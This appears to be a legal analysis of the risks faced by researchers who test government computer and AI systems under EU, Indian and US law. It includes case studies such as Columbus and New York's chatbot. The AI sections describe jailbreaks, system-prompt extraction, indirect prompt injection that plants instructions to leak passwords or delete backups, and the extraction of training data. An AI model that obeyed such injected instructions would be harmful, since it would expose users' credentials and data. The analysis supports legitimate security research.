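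Rampášek and colleagues find the present protection fragmented and insufficient. They propose an EU-wide safe harbour with compulsory disclosure procedures and a legal exemption for good-faith research. A common exemption would help the student far more than another national one, but governments that disagree about publication, police systems and failed tests would have to accept the same conditions. Until they do, she is safest with written permission from both the Portuguese city and the company that runs the server.

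## Liability for copying data, publishing findings and breaking other laws

A researcher who has the right to enter a system can still be liable for keeping the data in it, publishing that data, or breaking a digital lock. An agency's permission to access its computer does not bind the citizens whose records the researcher has seen or the contractor whose software the researcher has criticised, and either may have a claim against the researcher.

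### Copying records as proof

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats even consulting personal data as "processing". If a tester finds that a benefits website in an EU country shows strangers' files, and saves 200 of them in case officials deny the flaw, the processing starts when the tester views the first file. Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data is a "controller" and must follow the regulation. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, but gathering evidence about a public body is unlikely to qualify.

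A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. The tester can hardly ask 200 strangers for consent, so the best candidate is a "legitimate interest", which applies if the processing is necessary and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. One of the regulation's recitals accepts network security as such an interest for public authorities, emergency response teams and providers of networks or security services. It doesn't mention independent researchers, who would have to argue that the same reasoning applies to them. That argument is reasonable if the tester copied one file but poor if they copied 200, because the regulation also forbids collecting more data than the purpose requires. If the files mention illnesses or disabilities, the tester also needs a ground that applies to health data.

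The GDPR's research provisions relax some duties, such as informing the people concerned, if the researcher takes precautions like replacing names with codes. The provisions don't by themselves supply a legal ground for processing personal data. To rely on them, an amateur would have to persuade the data protection authority that looking for a flaw in one website is scientific research.

Each member state must make the exceptions for journalism that are needed to protect free expression, so the protection varies by country. People who aren't professional journalists can also qualify. In *Buivids* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man who had filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify under an earlier version of the rule, if his only aim was to inform the public. A tester who describes a flaw on a blog could make the same argument, but it would not justify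 publishing names that aren't necessary to the story. The Belgian researcher fined over his study of tweets made roughly that mistake.

Data protection authorities can fine a controller up to €20 million, though the Belgian fine was far smaller. People whose data is in the files can also sue for harm, including distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that claimants must prove they suffered distress, but that it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Neither a hacking exemption nor an agency's disclosure policy removes these claims.

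India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will impose similar duties, but most have not yet started. The government published the rules on 13 November 2025 and deferred the main obligations for eighteen months, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025). They will therefore start in May 2027 unless the government has shortened the transition. The minister said he wanted to do so, according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* (2025). Until then, the main risk in India from copying records is a compensation claim under section 43 of the IT Act.

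Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* describes broad exemptions for research and for publicly disclosed data. Neither fits leaked data well. The public-data exemption applies if the person concerned published the data or if somebody had a legal duty to publish it. An agency that exposes a database by mistake had no such duty. The research exemption requires the researcher to follow government standards and not to use the data to make decisions about the individuals in it. The Act has no exemption for journalism.

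A tester might have a stronger claim to the exemption for detecting breaches of the law, since an agency that leaves records open may be breaking this Act. The tester would still have to keep the copies secure. A new Data Protection Board will impose the penalties, which can reach 2.5 billion rupees for poor security, but the Act gives no compensation to the people whose data is in the files.

### How little data proves a flaw

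One record is usually enough to show that a website gives strangers' files to anyone who requests them, and it can belong to a friend who has agreed to the test. If the tester has already opened a stranger's file, a screenshot with the name and number blacked out is enough. If the tester also reports the exact time and web address, the agency can find the request in its server logs and see which record it sent. To show the scale of the problem, the tester can report that the record numbers seem to run in sequence and leave the agency to count the exposed records.

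An agency may deny a tester's findings. India's school board said its exposed marking site held only sample data, and one redacted screenshot could not have disproved that. A tester who expects a denial can ask the national response team to repeat the test, so that an official body sees the records and the tester does not have to keep them. If that is not possible, keeping one unredacted record in encrypted storage is much easier to defend than keeping hundreds. The tester should delete that record after the repair but keep the notes and the redacted screenshot, which may be the only evidence that the test was small.

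### Claims by the system's owner

The CFAA allows civil suits as well as criminal prosecution. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation, including a government body, can sue for compensation and a court order. They must show that the access was unauthorised and that it involved one of several kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

That threshold is easy to reach because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage. An agency that hires investigators at $300 an hour will pass it on the third working day, even if the tester changed nothing. The tester can reply that the agency would have had to repair the flaw anyway. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court also remarked that the statute is concerned with technological harms, such as corrupted files, which helps to exclude claims for embarrassment. Advance authorisation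 defeats the agency's claim, but the Justice Department's charging policy does not.

In India, a person "affected" by an act listed in section 43 can claim compensation. The claimant could be the agency, its contractor or a citizen whose file the tester copied. An adjudicating officer decides claims of up to 50 million rupees, and the civil courts hear larger ones. In 2003 the central government appointed the information technology secretary of each state to this role, so when a state agency claims against a tester, a senior official of the same state's government may decide the case. The tester can appeal to a tribunal and then to the High Court.

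Under section 47, the officer must consider how much the person gained, how much loss they caused and whether they did it repeatedly. An honest tester who opened one record should therefore owe little, but only permission defeats the claim entirely.

### Secrecy and defamation

Section 5 of India's Official Secrets Act of 1923 makes it a crime to wrongly keep or pass on a "secret official code or pass word", with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a password was secret if the agency had sent it to every visitor's browser. The risk is more serious for a tester who publishes details of a defence or police system. The Act has no exception for research or for publication in the public interest.

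Government bodies generally can't sue for defamation in the United States or India, but individual officials and contractors can. In India defamation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, and truth is a defence only if publication was for the public good. Testers can lower this risk by reporting only what they saw. Someone who entered an examiner's account and found the controls for entering marks can say that a stranger could have changed marks there, but would need other evidence to say that anyone did.

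A 2024 EU directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded civil claims against people who speak on matters of public interest, and order the claimant to pay the costs. It covers only cases with a cross-border element, so it is more likely to help a researcher sued by a foreign software supplier than one sued by a domestic supplier.

### Columbus and David Ross

A criminal group called Rhysida broke into the network of the city of Columbus, Ohio, in July 2024. When nobody bought all of the stolen data at auction, the group posted 3.1 terabytes of it on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software, according to SecurityWeek. ABC News' *Mayor of Columbus, Ohio, says ransomware attackers stole corrupted, unusable data* reports that the mayor called the data unusable on 13 August. David Leroy Ross, whom the city did not accuse of entering its network, had downloaded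 a copy of the data and took it to reporters immediately after the mayor's statement.

Reporters then contacted people whose names were in the files. Over the next two weeks Ross gave more interviews and, according to the city, threatened to build a website for the data. On 28 August journalists told officials that Ross had shown them records that he said identified undercover police officers and child victims of crime.

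The city sued the next morning. The City of Columbus' *Complaint* (2024) sought damages for invasion of privacy, negligence and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own), and for alleged crimes including receiving stolen property and intimidating victims and witnesses. None of these claims depended on how Ross had got into a computer, so a hacking exemption like Belgium's would not have protected him against them.

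The city also asked for an order before Ross could respond. The City of Columbus' *Motion for Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) argued that few residents had the skills to find the files on the dark web, that Ross was making the files accessible to everyone, and that an order would not harm him because he had no right to the data. Judge Kim Brown signed the Franklin County Court of Common Pleas' *Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) about seven hours after the city filed its motion.

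The city had a strong case for keeping individual files private. Passing on a victim's statement can still do harm after a criminal has posted it, and Ross could have shown the extent of the leak without circulating anything that identified a victim. But an order would also affect Ross's interest in speaking and the public's interest in hearing him, which the city ignored when it claimed that an order would not harm him. The mayor had called the data unusable sixteen days before the city told a judge that its release could endanger police officers. Residents knew the mayor's statement was wrong mainly because of Ross.

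American law gives some protection to people in Ross's position. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. Ross could have used that argument to defend disclosing the size of the leak and the kinds of data in it, but it would have been weaker for disclosing a particular victim's file. No court ruled on the argument, because the two sides settled.

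The city and Ross agreed to a temporary injunction in September and a permanent one on 25 October, and the city cannot bring the same claims again. The final terms were narrower than the city's first request, which would also have barred Ross from accessing or downloading the data. Under the agreement filed in the Franklin County Court of Common Pleas, he may share files with the city's lawyers and designated police officers, and may publish files if the city attorney agrees in writing that they are public records.

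The text of the injunction bans Ross from disseminating data. The Columbus City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney Zach Klein Announces Agreement to Resolve Cyber Intrusion Lawsuit* (2024) confirms that he may still tell the media about the intrusion and the kinds of data it exposed. WOSU's *Columbus city attorney drops lawsuit against cybersecurity whistleblower* (2024) instead describes the injunction as a limit on what he can discuss. The judge had not yet approved the agreement when the city announced it. Ross said the suit had damaged the city's relations with security researchers, according to The Record.

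### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue and choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving a loss. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Software that federal employees write as part of their jobs is not protected by copyright in the United States, but software written by contractors usually is.

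The exemption for good-faith security research, from which the Justice Department borrowed its definition, lets researchers bypass the digital locks on a lawfully acquired device, such as a second-hand voting machine. They may do the same on somebody else's computer only "with the authorization of the owner or operator", so the exemption does not cover uninvited testing of a government web server. The rule on govinfo also states that qualifying for the exemption is no defence under the CFAA or any other law.

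In 2024 researchers asked for a further exemption to test the trustworthiness of AI models, such as by looking for bias. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of this work, and a Commerce Department agency supported an exemption that would not require the operator's permission. Opponents, including film and music companies, argued that the request was too broad and that the real obstacle to the research was terms of service.

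The head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not what held it back. Researchers had described three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login does control access, and hacking one could break section 1201. But researchers said they opened new accounts after a ban or used valid ones against the terms of service, and most trial courts have held that using a valid login is not circumvention.
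- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down to stay under the cap is complying with it.
- **Safeguards against harmful answers.** Filters, hidden instructions and training don't require a user to supply anything special to get in, and countless prompts pass through them. The system handles an adversarial prompt like any other.

The Office also found little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. One team cut short its tests of a Chinese chatbot because the company suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The team did not say that copyright law had deterred it, and an exemption would not have restored the accounts.

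The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office did what the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked for when it clarified that common techniques do not violate section 1201. The Office's reasoning carries weight but does not bind a court. The Commerce Department agency thought some prompts might count as circumvention, and a judge could agree.

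The existing security exemption runs until October 2027 and will probably continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it. In October 2026 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

### Claims from other countries

Section 75 of India's IT Act extends the Act to people of any nationality whose conduct outside India involves a computer in India. A student in Ohio who opens a stranger's file on a server in Mumbai could therefore owe compensation under section 43, or face charges under section 70 if the server belongs to a protected system.

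India would find it hard to enforce either from a distance. It would need an American court's help to collect the money. The extradition treaty between the two countries covers only conduct that both punish with more than a year in prison, and the basic CFAA offence carries at most one year. A harmless test would therefore usually fall outside the treaty, but a test for private gain might not. The student takes a much greater risk by travelling to India, where the police can arrest them without an extradition request.

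The UN Convention against Cybercrime would make it easier for states to pursue suspects and collect electronic evidence abroad. It requires states to punish intentional access "without right". They may, but need not, limit the offence to people who infringe a security measure or have a dishonest intent, so a country with a law as broad as section 43 could make every breach of that law a crime and still comply.

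Security researchers objected to this during the negotiations. In February 2024 EFF sent the negotiators a letter on behalf of more than a hundred signatories, who wanted the treaty to require criminal intent so that it would not cover good-faith testing. They also objected to a power to compel people who know a system to help the authorities search it, which could force a researcher to reveal an unfixed flaw. The final text mentions the contribution of legitimate security research among measures to prevent crime, but only as far as national law permits such research, so it gives an accused researcher no defence.

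The UN Convention against Cybercrime is almost certainly not in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN office responsible for it. At the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 71 states and the European Union signed it, the United Nations reported, but signing does not make a state a party. The United States did not sign then and said it was still reviewing the text, according to The Record. Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported in the spring of 2026 that Vietnam was only the third state to ratify. The treaty will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so governments still have time to exempt researchers in the laws they pass to implement it.

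## Whether testing an AI system is computer access

Computer-crime laws punish people for accessing computer systems without authorisation. A person who tests a public chatbot usually types into the same box as every other visitor, yet may obtain information the operator meant to withhold, such as the bot's hidden instructions or another citizen's file. The American, Indian and European statutes don't say whether this counts as access, and no court appears to have decided whether an adversarial prompt can be unauthorised access.

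### Four kinds of test

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes the layers a message to a chatbot passes through. A filter first drops messages on forbidden subjects. The software then adds a system prompt to the rest, which is a set of instructions from the operator that users don't see. The model writes an answer, and a second filter checks it. Some bots can also look things up in a database or use other tools, such as one that books appointments.

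Researchers test an AI system in four ways. They may ask ordinary questions and check whether the answers are right. They may send adversarial prompts to get past the system's filters and instructions, or write prompts that make it misuse its connected data or tools. Or they may send thousands of queries and use the answers to reconstruct the model or its training data.

### New York's business chatbot

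Asking an AI system ordinary questions carries the least legal risk and can still expose serious faults. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot built on Microsoft's cloud platform. Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*.

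The reporters were using the bot for its intended purpose, so they needed no special protection from hacking laws. The city had opened the page to the public, which would also give an Indian tester implied permission. Asking a question does not infringe a security measure under the EU directive.

Despite the tests, the bot was still online in April 2024, when The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quoted a recorded panel discussion with Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services. Kim had said "That can't happen to government" after mentioning an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer a wrong answer about refunds.

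In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He put its cost at about half a million dollars. His office had no date for its removal on 30 January, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), but VICE describes it as already gone. The city had kept the bot running for nearly two years after its errors were publicly proven, and the decision to end it seems to have been based at least as much on cost as on those errors.

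### Is tricking a machine a way of entering it?

The legal difficulty begins when a tester tries to make the system misbehave. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues raised this problem in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), years before governments began to offer chatbots like New York's. Three of them had shown that someone who understands a driverless car's vision system can fool it. According to Calo, such techniques manipulate the model that controls a computer without breaking into the computer, and may force lawmakers to reconsider what hacking is.

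Boing Boing's *Danger Will Robinson* (2018) quotes the paper's comparison between someone who defaces a stop sign to mislead a car and a shoplifter who wears make-up to fool a shop's face-recognition system. The shoplifter has every right to wear make-up, but the two cases look much alike under the CFAA because each person deliberately sends a computer information that will make it misperceive something. If this counts as hacking, the statute covers people who never typed anything into a computer; otherwise, the main American hacking law may not apply to someone who causes a crash by defacing a sign.

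*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) traces the problem to the CFAA's wording, much of which concerns whether someone accessed or damaged a system. Tricking an AI system may not obviously do either. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that the Supreme Court would read the statute narrowly and argued that this would improve security in the long run. The Court did so a year later in *Van Buren*, but its test of whether the gates to a system are up or down is hard to apply to a model whose answers change with the wording of the question.

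### The "areas" of a model

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar apply *Van Buren* to adversarial prompts that only draw out information. A tester who got past a login to reach a system they had no permission to use would almost certainly be liable, whatever their motive. With a public chatbot, the tester is allowed to use the input box, so liability depends on whether the prompt took them into another area that was closed to them.

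Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two answers. Some passages describe a person entering a closed area. On that reading, a tester who talks a bot into revealing its system prompt is like a thief who tricks someone behind a locked door into telling a secret, without going in. Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are "off limits", without requiring entry. On that reading, getting an answer that a filter or an instruction was supposed to block could be enough. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

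They also suggest that treating the model as one large database would widen liability. But this approach could just as easily narrow liability, because someone who is allowed to query the whole database has no off-limits area to enter.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, is more confident that the statute applies. He argues that code sets the limits on what a bot may produce, and that deliberately bypassing that code is access without authorisation. He compares adversarial prompts with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal, so Kilovaty would treat adversarial prompts the same way. He also thinks that an answer the model generates on the spot is information the user has "obtained".

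The analogy to SQL injection depends on what the bot can reach. SQL injection gives an attacker access to closed records, whereas a user who persuades a bot to write an insulting poem about the mayor gains no such access. Kilovaty concedes that it is hard to say whether a content filter is a real barrier or what Kerr calls a speed bump. He suggests that liability may need to depend more on what the user intended and what the model produced. That would protect most testers, but not necessarily those who check whether a bot will produce dangerous material, because a successful test produces that material.

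*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompts as hacking. The user has asked a question that the model will answer against its maker's wishes, without faking a password or bypassing an actual code restriction. This is the better reading for a public chatbot with no connected data. Anyone can get round many refusals by rewording the request, so they are poor evidence that access is blocked, and American judges are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of safeguards against harmful answers when it considered digital locks in 2024.

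### Two court cases about AI tools

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, asked a court to treat adversarial prompts as a CFAA violation. The company accused a co-founder of Pathway Medical, a rival, of cyberattacks on its platform. The alleged attacks were messages asking the chatbot to reveal its instructions, in one case after an innocent question about an antibiotic.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that the dispute concerned a single 15-minute chat, that the bot had kept answering that the question was outside its scope, and that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. Pathway's position on registration was weaker. OpenEvidence asked American doctors for an official identification number, and alleged that Pathway's co-founder, a Canadian doctor who had none, had entered an invalid one. A judge might have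 seen this as getting past an identity check, which is more like a gate than the bot's refusal to answer.

No judge ruled on either point. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, a defendant in another of its suits, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It planned to pursue the same allegations in one of its other cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that by early November it had also agreed to settle with a third competitor, leaving only one suit.

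The most useful appeal ruling is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity's web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who has an account there. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, then sued and won a temporary order. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. It held that "access" means entering a computer system, that the CFAA punishes people, and that the assistant was a tool. On the evidence so far, the user, rather than Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

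The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to those facts and said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. Still, it warned against turning everyday computer use into a crime and described the statute's purpose as preventing hacking, which should help a tester who only asked strange questions. The ruling is less favorable to testers who send an AI agent to examine a government website, because if the agent is only a tool, the person who sent it is the one who accessed the site.

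### Prompts that reach connected data

Suppose a city's benefits chatbot can read every case file but is instructed to show visitors only their own. A tester gets it to display a stranger's file. The tester can argue that the chatbot opened the file, using access the city had given it. A prosecutor could answer with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case that a tool does not access anything by itself, so the person directing it does. The defence would reply that the user in that case was running their own browser, whereas the city owned and configured the chatbot.

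The prosecutor probably has the better argument. The file was in a database that the tester could not open directly, and Kilovaty's comparison with SQL injection fits this case well. If the agency is federal, the database may also be a nonpublic government computer even though the chatbot is public, which would make the separate trespass offence relevant too. A tester can avoid the problem by asking for the file of a friend who has agreed to the test, but may still lack the agency's permission.

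Testers can also hide instructions in a web page or document for an AI system to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* gives examples such as hidden comments telling an agent to leak passwords and commands to delete backups. Albert and colleagues think the CFAA's access offence fits such attacks poorly, because the user who opens the page does not intend any unauthorised access. Even if the legal case is weaker, testing a live government system this way is risky, because a tester who puts hidden text in a form cannot know which official's account it will run in or what that account can do.

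### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Someone who copies a model through repeated queries may send only permitted questions, but the number of them can create legal risk. A separate part of the CFAA punishes people who knowingly send a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. American courts generally don't count disclosing information as damage, but they do count slowing a system down. In a case that Albert and colleagues discuss, a trade union's campaign of calls and emails hampered a company's ability to send and receive its own, and an appeals court accepted this as damage. A tester who spreads queries over several weeks therefore runs less risk than one who sends them all in an afternoon.

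It is also uncertain whether a plain-English sentence is a "command" under the statute. In 2008 the public transport authority in Massachusetts argued that students would violate this provision by giving a conference talk on how to ride its trains for free. At a hearing, the judge said that the authority's reading was probably wrong, but the case settled before he could write an opinion. His remark helps testers only a little, because it concerned talking to an audience rather than typing to a machine. Albert and colleagues add that punishing someone for an English prompt, such as a request to ignore instructions, could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

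Queries can also make a model output text from its training data. Researchers have done this to ChatGPT by telling it to repeat one word forever. If a public body had trained its model on case files, the output might contain personal details, and a tester in the EU who saved them would have duties under data protection law.

### Adversarial prompts in India and the EU

India's IT Act defines access so broadly that every message to a government chatbot counts. An agency that puts a chatbot online gives permission for ordinary questions, but it could argue that this permission doesn't cover making the chatbot break its rules, and that copying the system prompt is "extracting" data under section 43. The section also forbids diminishing the value or utility of information in a computer, which an agency might allege if a tester published instructions the agency wanted to keep secret.

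The tester's best reply is that the agency invited the public to type anything. Section 43 doesn't define how far such an invitation extends, so the tester must guess what is permitted, as must someone who changes a number in a web address. A crime under section 66 would still require dishonesty or fraud. Using deceptive prompts to extract an AI system's instructions, and then reporting how, should not meet that requirement unless the tester wanted some gain or meant to injure someone.

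The legal risk is much greater under Section 70 if the bot can query a protected system. A tester who writes a prompt to retrieve a record from that system could face the ten-year maximum sentence, even if the bot refuses.

Under the EU directive, liability depends on whether a filter or hidden instruction is a "security measure". A prosecutor could argue that the operator installed it to keep information from users. The defence could argue that it controls what the bot talks about, not who may enter. The defence's argument is stronger for a bot that refuses to discuss politics than for one that refuses to show other people's files.

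National law may be less favourable to testers. In Germany, the programmer who used a password from Modern Solution's software was convicted, which suggests that even weak protection can count as a barrier. In countries that don't require a barrier, such as Portugal and Romania, the tester may have to rely on the exemption for researchers. Romania's exemption bans deceiving staff, but the ordinary meaning of those words does not include deceiving software.

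### False profiles on hiring websites

A tester who applies for a service under invented names is using deception to measure discrimination. *Sandvig v. Sessions*, an early opinion in the leading American case, compares this method with the paired tests often used to uncover discrimination in housing and employment.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test hiring websites, including LinkedIn and Monster. They planned to invent job seekers and jobs and check whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. Each false profile would state that the person was not real. The sites' terms of service banned false information, so in 2016 they joined others in suing the US government. They argued that if the CFAA made this research a crime, it violated their freedom of speech.

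In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the government said that the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution, but the head of its computer-crime section testified that a prosecution was not "impossible". In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the threat was credible. He then held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that such terms are long and liable to change, and that enforcing them through criminal law risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

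Bates read the CFAA to mean that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password prompt that checks whether the user has a right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would use passwords from accounts they had created themselves and would pay where a site charged, so under this reading they would commit no CFAA offence. Bates dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question.

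Bates said, however, that breaking the terms might still have consequences in civil law. He also declined to decide whether a researcher could use false or borrowed business details to get past a check, as Wilson had once done on a recruitment site. Government services often verify identity, so their testers are more likely to face that question. The ruling also does not bind other judges, because it is a trial court's decision.

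### False applications to a public office

A false application to a government office can be a crime even if the tester is allowed to use the website. In the United States, section 1001 of Title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence a decision. An invented name and income on a benefits form clearly could, since a test of unequal treatment works only if the system processes the form as a real application. Prosecutors don't have to show that the tester wanted money or that anyone lost any.

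Courts have also applied this law to statements made to state agencies that run federally funded programmes. The Justice Department's leniency towards fictional accounts under the CFAA does not extend to this law.

Testers could also face fraud charges. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* warns that prosecutors commonly seek the more serious charge and would add wire fraud to a hacking case. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a tester who withdraws each application before the office pays anything has a good defence. That defence is much weaker if the tester receives the payment and then returns it. Inventing identity numbers is also risky, because presenting a false Social Security number as one's own with intent to deceive is a federal crime, and the number may belong to a real person.

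Wilson and Mislove's precaution of labelling every profile as fake would help show that a tester did not mean to deceive an official, but it could also ruin the experiment. The label may change the score if a language model reads the whole form, and an official who sees the label will probably discard the application.

In India, section 217 of the BNS sets a maximum of one year in prison for giving a public servant false information, knowing that the official is likely to do something they would not do if they knew the truth. If only an algorithm processed the form, a tester could argue that no public servant received the information, but that defence fails once a clerk opens the file. A court can take up the offence only on a written complaint from the official concerned or a superior, so the office being tested can influence whether the tester goes to trial.

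Cheating by personation under section 66D of the IT Act carries up to three years in prison. Indian law treats pretending to be an imaginary person as personation, but the prosecution must still prove cheating. It would have to show that the tester dishonestly or fraudulently obtained property, or that the deception caused or was likely to cause a harm the code lists, and wasting a few hours of an official's time may not qualify.

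The EU has no common offence of lying to a public office. In France, making a false declaration to obtain a benefit one is not entitled to is punishable by up to two years in prison. French courts can convict someone of discrimination even if the victim applied only to prove that it was happening. That rule makes such a test useful as evidence, but does not expressly excuse a false claim for public money. Testers in any country take less risk with an online eligibility checker that gives an estimate without submitting an application, although the checker may not use the same model as the office that decides.

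### Errors that are not security flaws

Most protections for researchers, including the US Justice Department's policy and the Belgian exemption, cover people who look for security flaws. New York's chatbot gave illegal advice in reply to ordinary questions, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

This gap didn't affect the reporters, who needed no exemption, but it does affect people who use riskier methods to find the same kind of fault. A researcher who sends adversarial prompts to make a federal chatbot leak personal data can say they were looking for a security flaw. Another researcher might send almost identical prompts to learn whether the chatbot has hidden instructions to discourage people from appealing a denial of benefits. The second discovery may matter more to the public, but the instructions are working as the agency intended, so they are hard to describe as a security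 flaw.

Bias tests have the same problem, because a secure system can still discriminate unlawfully. A tester could argue that a model is insecure if anyone can manipulate it into discriminating. But that argument doesn't cover a system that discriminates in ordinary use, which is worse for the public.

In 2018, Calo and colleagues argued that companies that fail to guard their AI products against being tricked are as irresponsible as those with inadequate security. They also wanted the research exemption to cover work aimed at "improvement and accountability". Accountability is broad enough to include searching for bias or unlawful advice.

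A definition that broad could also protect almost any intrusion into a government system, including a journalist's search through a minister's files, because the intruder could claim to be serving accountability. By contrast, a judge can usually tell whether someone was looking for a security flaw. The kind of access may be a better dividing line than the purpose. Asking a public chatbot unwelcome questions exposes no one's records, so a law could protect that for any research purpose and keep stricter conditions for tests that access personal data or involve submitting false claims.

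## Protections that evaluators of government AI would need

Protecting people who ask public chatbots unwelcome questions would help with only some government AI. The public cannot query the models that select welfare recipients for investigation, for example, so evaluators of those models need a right to inspect that requires the agency to show them the model, its data or its test results. They also need protection from liability, because someone with a right to read a model's documents could still be sued for publishing them.

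### The case for protection

The argument for protecting outside evaluators runs roughly as follows:

1. Government AI harms people in ways that the responsible agencies miss or leave uncorrected.
2. Outsiders find some of these faults.
3. Legal risk stops some outsiders from looking, or from reporting what they find.
4. Legal protection would reduce that fear without sheltering people who do harm.
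5. Governments should therefore protect outside evaluators.

*It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes MiDAS, a system Michigan launched about ten years earlier to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. MiDAS had an error rate of 93% and automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of people who qualified for them. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. In 2021 more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the system, but the bill never got out of committee.

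One fault in a model can affect everyone it scores, and those people often can't find out why they lost their money. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, told Feathers that people need to pinpoint the reason for a cut before they can challenge it. A flawed model might still be an improvement on the staff it replaces, since caseworkers make mistakes too, and we can't tell from one disastrous system how many others are faulty.

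Outside researchers have a good record of finding faults in AI models that anyone can use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, lists faults they found after release, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages. The paper concerns commercial models, which governments also use to build chatbots. There is much less evidence of outsiders finding faults in the scoring models that only officials can use.

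The evidence on deterrence is weaker. Longpre's group drew on informal conversations with colleagues, who described choosing milder tests and sharing findings only with friends. The group acknowledges that this sample leaves out people the risk had already deterred. The group also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work.

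In a survey that the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published in 2016, 60% of the security researchers who responded gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure. But 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so fear had not stopped most of them from reporting. The survey predates public chatbots and did not deal specifically with government systems. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who test government AI.

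Legal protection for researchers could shelter abuse, depending on its conditions. Longpre's group argues that a safe harbour based on conduct gives criminals little protection, because investigators can check afterwards whether a person followed the rules. After reading a draft of the group's paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety. This suggests that at least one company considered the risk acceptable, though it does not show that more research followed.

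The argument for legal protection is most convincing for tests that expose nobody's records and disrupt no service, because protecting those tests would do little harm even if few researchers feared legal action. Protection for more intrusive tests needs stricter conditions.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with the help of the consultancy Accenture, to choose which recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and examined it with the magazine WIRED.

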